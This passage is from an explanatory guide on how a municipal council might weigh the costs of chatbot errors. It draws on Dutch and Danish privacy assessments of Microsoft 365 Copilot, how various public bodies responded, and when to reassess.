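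Undisclosed training data belongs in the error rate. It would be a mistake to add a separate sum for it, because any wrong answers that result from gaps in the data are already errors, and the council would count them twice. What the council doesn't know about the data should make it less sure that its test covered the chatbot's weak spots. It could reflect this by extending the upper end of the error rate from 9% to, say, 15%. Summaries would then cost at most €3 and still pass. A use that passed at 9% and failed at 15% would need more testing on the topics the council had not tried. (A council may also object to a model trained on pirated books, but that is a question of principle and does not change how often the answers are wrong.)

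### What the sum leaves out

An average can hide rare but terrible outcomes. The €500 average could mean that every wrong answer about benefits costs around €500, or that out of every 100 wrong answers, 99 cost €100 each and one costs €40,100 because a family loses its home. The rule gives the same answer in both cases. At 400 questions a month, unreviewed advice would lead to about 96 accepted errors a year, so in the second case about one family a year would lose its home.

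The council should first exclude uses that would breach someone's rights and apply the rule only to the rest. A claimant still has a right to equal treatment, and to a truthful reason for a refusal, even if the council saves €4 on each of its other letters. The council's legal duties for high-risk systems also apply however much money the system saves.

A chatbot's benefits and harms often fall on different people. Veldhaven saves caseworker time, while the claimant bears most of the €500. A slightly faster answer may be worth €1 to her, so even the restricted version, with its €2 of expected harm, could leave her worse off. The council could promise to compensate anyone who loses money by following the chatbot's wrong advice, as the tribunal forced Air Canada to do. The council would then bear more of the cost as well as receive the benefit, although money cannot repair every loss.

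These limits can change a decision. If Veldhaven added the €3 review to the restricted version, accepted errors would fall from about 19 a year to five, but the gain per answer would shrink from €2 to €0.50. On money alone, Veldhaven would skip the review. The review is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is valued at more than €1,000, and a council might reasonably think that a month without income is worse than that.

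### Four high risks, then two medium ones

Public bodies that have assessed office chatbots have mostly graded the risks as low, medium or high, without estimating the financial cost of errors. The best-documented case is the Dutch data protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The consultancy Privacy Company carried it out for SLM Rijk, the government's negotiating office, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes.

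The first version, in December 2024, found four high risks. SLM Rijk told government bodies that they could not yet use the product in compliance with privacy law. It had repeatedly asked Microsoft for measures and suggested some itself, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments.

The IBD, the information security service for Dutch municipalities, explained the four risks to its members in a February 2025 note. The September 2025 grades come from Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025).

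| Risk | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask for the data Microsoft holds on their use get incomplete and incomprehensible answers | High | Low |
| Microsoft does not document what data it collects about use | High | Low |
| Microsoft keeps that data so long that someone could identify the people in it | High | Medium |
| Copilot generates wrong or incomplete personal data and users do not notice | High | Medium |

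Microsoft could reduce the first three risks by explaining or changing what it did with data. In 2024 it could formally keep data about an employee's use for as long as she remained a user, plus 180 days. The IBD noted that this could exceed ten years. By September 2025 Microsoft had set a limit of 18 months, which Privacy Company still considered excessive.

The last risk combines hallucination and automation bias. In its note, the IBD objects that a warning under each answer that it may be wrong is not enough, that the chat format encourages misplaced trust, and that Microsoft does too little to make users pause before accepting an answer. Microsoft claimed that Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable but did not show customers its measurements. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reports that SURF gave the same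 risk as a reason for advising its members against Copilot in December 2024.

For the update, Privacy Company intercepted Copilot's network traffic and recorded 208 types of event that Copilot reported to Microsoft, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The testers also asked Copilot, which had access to ten articles in the organisation's files, about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but every reference linked to the same one of the ten articles, so a user who clicked on any of the links would have found a real document.

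This example is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how often it happens. The improvement from high to medium also rested partly on Microsoft's promise to change the interface to encourage people to check, but Microsoft kept the details confidential and had not yet made the changes. It had published only four sentences on the purpose of a new filter for "workplace harms", which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees.

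SURF then dropped its general advice against Copilot and told members to be cautious and to weigh each type of use. Members had to write clear policies, monitor the quality of work produced with Copilot, block its access to the Bing search engine and send SURF copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data. Privacy Company stressed that the risks it rated low were low only if organisations took the recommended measures, and that those it rated medium could become high again.

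Blocking Bing protects privacy but may raise the error rate. The IBD warned that without Bing, Copilot gives less accurate answers based on older information. It also noted that many municipalities keep outdated documents, which Copilot can draw on. A council that follows the advice to block Bing should therefore test Copilot's accuracy with Bing switched off.

SURF had planned to look again after half a year, and the result came in May 2026. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Microsoft's public sector lead, de Ranitz (2026), reports that SLM and SURF left their recommendation unchanged and that the same two medium risks remain. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this account and emphasises in the headline that public bodies can still deploy the product. But Kuipers (2026), writing for the University of Twente's news site in September, agrees on the main point. *Eerste UT’ers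 mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* reports that SURF still saw some privacy risks despite Microsoft's improvements.

De Ranitz responds to the accuracy risk by saying that Copilot supports users and does not decide for them, so they should review its output. This leaves the deployer to manage how often users accept that output. After 17 months of negotiation, the risks that Microsoft had not reduced to low included the one that depends on how people read Copilot's answers.

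### What others did with the same assessment

Amsterdam refused to use Microsoft Copilot. In a statement quoted in *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025), by the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), the city said that the risks meant it could not use Copilot safely and legally, and that Microsoft had to remove them first. The statement refers to discontinuing a pilot, but PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) reports that the pilot was only a plan and that VNG had to correct its article. The decision is hard to judge because it is unclear what the city had intended to use Copilot for. Amsterdam did have some experience with chatbots, since 150 of its civil servants had already used a different one for four weeks, according to the municipality's *Generative AI pilot prompt analysis* (2024).

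The safety region that coordinates emergency services in the Amsterdam area read the same assessment and kept Copilot. The Algorithm Register's *Microsoft CoPilot* entry from March 2025 describes the region's conditions for using it. Employees may not enter internal or confidential information, and they must always check the output, with a second check by a colleague if necessary. The region also switched off some of the links between Copilot and its other Microsoft software.

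The two decisions can be reconciled, because Amsterdam seems to have judged Copilot as a whole, while the safety region judged a narrow use of it. Three of the four high risks concerned data about Copilot's users. A rule against confidential prompts doesn't reduce those risks, but it does make Copilot less likely to produce false statements about a resident. The IBD also distinguished between uses. It qualified the assessment's advice against using Copilot by adding "for processing personal data", because a text about an event for residents carries little or no risk.

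Following SURF's caution about the full version of Copilot, Radboud University instead offers staff Copilot Chat, which cannot read their emails and files, according to the university's *Microsoft Copilot Chat* page. This exposes less personal data, but the chatbot also cannot use documents that could have corrected its answers.

The Dutch benefits agency UWV made a more contentious choice when it replaced Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, with Copilot Chat. Members of parliament asked how UWV had assessed the product's privacy, and about which personal data the pilot could process and dependence on an American supplier (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Dutch IT Channel's *UWV test Microsoft AI* reports that the minister called the pilot temporary and strictly limited. Dependence on a supplier matters, but it doesn't belong in the rule, because a European chatbot with a higher error rate would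 still give claimants more wrong answers.

All these organisations had to decide for themselves. In their June 2025 slides, *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, who work on vendor compliance at SURF, describe an assessment as advice and SURF's members as ultimately responsible.

### Denmark allows more

The Danish state went further than the Dutch. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, comes from the agency that manages Denmark's public finances and the state's IT agency, which serves about 42,000 users. It covers three uses:

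- general internal work, such as drafting tender documents or summarising a report
- a support chat for employees with questions about holiday rules or accounting
- casework on citizens' matters, including drafts of letters and decisions

It concludes that authorities can use Copilot lawfully and that, with effective measures, the overall risk is low to medium. This conclusion does not cover automated decisions, profiling or a chatbot that citizens use themselves.

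Drafting decisions about citizens is close to the work that Veldhaven has forbidden for now. The Danish agencies recognised the danger, and their 11 risks include hallucinations that lead to wrong decisions, staff using the tool for unapproved purposes, and human review that is largely ineffective because of automation bias. Another is that decisions are automated in practice because the official merely signs them.

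The favourable grade applies only "with effective measures". The agency's own data protection officer called the dependence on organisational measures a central concern. A Danish authority that trains its caseworkers and requires them to review every draft won't know whether these measures are effective until it counts how many wrong drafts get through, which it could do with a seeded-error test. In Veldhaven's example, even a review that caught 90% of errors was not enough for benefit advice.

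The assessment also instructs each authority to add the details of its own use. This is sensible because the third use covers both a letter confirming an appointment and a decision to stop someone's benefits, and an authority that relied on the general grade alone would treat them alike. An accepted error might cost €20 in the letter and thousands of euros in the decision.

### Does refusal drive staff to unapproved tools?

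People who favour approval argue that employees will use chatbots anyway. De Ranitz asks organisations to consider the security risks of uncontrolled "bring your own AI". The University of Twente planned a Copilot pilot for 250 employees from late September 2026. Its chief information security officer told Kuipers that many people already used AI and that it was better to provide it safely than to hold it back.

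This argument clearly has some merit. Visser (2026) also reported, in the June news round-up *Kort*, that employees were arranging their own AI at work. An approved product comes with a contract, and at Twente the supplier may not train on what staff type. An employee using a free chatbot on her phone may have neither protection. Amsterdam forbids its civil servants to use free consumer versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Generatieve A.I. en Amsterdam*, but a ban alone does not stop them from opening an app at their desks.

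The argument does not account for how much use would move to private chatbots. Unreviewed benefit advice loses Veldhaven €6 per answer. Suppose the same advice from a private chatbot loses €8 because it cannot search the council's documents. If refusal moves half the questions to private chatbots, the average loss is €4 per question, less than the €6 under approval. Approval would be better only if more than three-quarters of the questions moved. If caseworkers also pasted medical details into the private chatbot and the loss rose to €16, the threshold would fall to about 38%.

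Approving a chatbot can also lead more people to use one. Some of Veldhaven's 600 employees would never have tried a chatbot on a benefit claim if the council had not put one in their word processor. Microsoft sells the approved chatbot, so it is a poor judge of how dangerous the unapproved ones are.

The concern that staff may use private chatbots is a much stronger reason to offer them something than to approve a particular risky use. Veldhaven can allow drafting and summaries, which removes most of the reason to use a private chatbot, and still forbid benefit advice until the restricted version has passed its test. An anonymous survey would give the council a rough idea of how many caseworkers already ask a private chatbot about claims. If many do, the council should hurry with the restricted version.

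### When to assess again

A verdict applies to one product with certain functions and terms, any of which can change within weeks. On June 22, 2026, less than a month after Microsoft announced the result of the reassessment, Visterin (2026), in *Copilot Cowork wereldwijd algemeen beschikbaar*, reported that Microsoft had released Copilot Cowork worldwide. It carries out long tasks on its own, using several tools, and delivers a finished result. This gives an employee fewer chances to notice a mistake along the way, so an acceptance rate from single drafts would not apply. Visterin also reported that Microsoft might use the Chinese model DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative. That could change the error rate and the training data without changing the product's name.

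Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences offered Copilot because it came with the school's Microsoft 365 package, but restricted its use after changes like these. The head of the school's IT department told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*, that changes in Copilot's terms and capabilities meant the school could no longer sufficiently vouch for safe and responsible use. The school is preparing to introduce EduGenAI, which SURF is developing with national partners. The department head expects open models to make it easier to consider where the training data came from. SURF (2026) has promised its members access to its AI infrastructure from January 2027, so some staff and students may have to manage with a restricted tool until then, or find their own.

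Veldhaven should write its triggers down before the launch, when nobody yet depends on the chatbot.

| What changes | What the council does |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Reruns the 200 requests and reads the new training summary |
| The product gains a function, such as carrying out tasks by itself | Keeps it switched off until the council has assessed it as a new use |
| The terms on data or permitted uses change | Repeats the data protection assessment and checks whether the provider still allows the use |
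| Employees use the chatbot for something outside the purpose statement | Stops that use, or tests and approves it |
| A rule or by-law changes | Updates the documents and tests questions about the new rule |
| A resident suffers serious harm, or several complain about the same error | Suspends the use, finds the other people affected and recalculates the cost of an accepted error |
| A legal deadline approaches, such as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses | Checks every approved use against the new duties |
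| Six months pass without any of these | Marks a fresh sample of drafts and repeats the seeded-error test |

The council should also put the thresholds in writing. For the restricted benefit advice, Veldhaven could suspend the use if a new sample shows an error rate above 2%, the point at which the use is no longer worthwhile. Without a number, each small rise is easy to excuse. The council should also name someone who can switch off a use the same day, without waiting for a meeting. New York's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after journalists published its errors.
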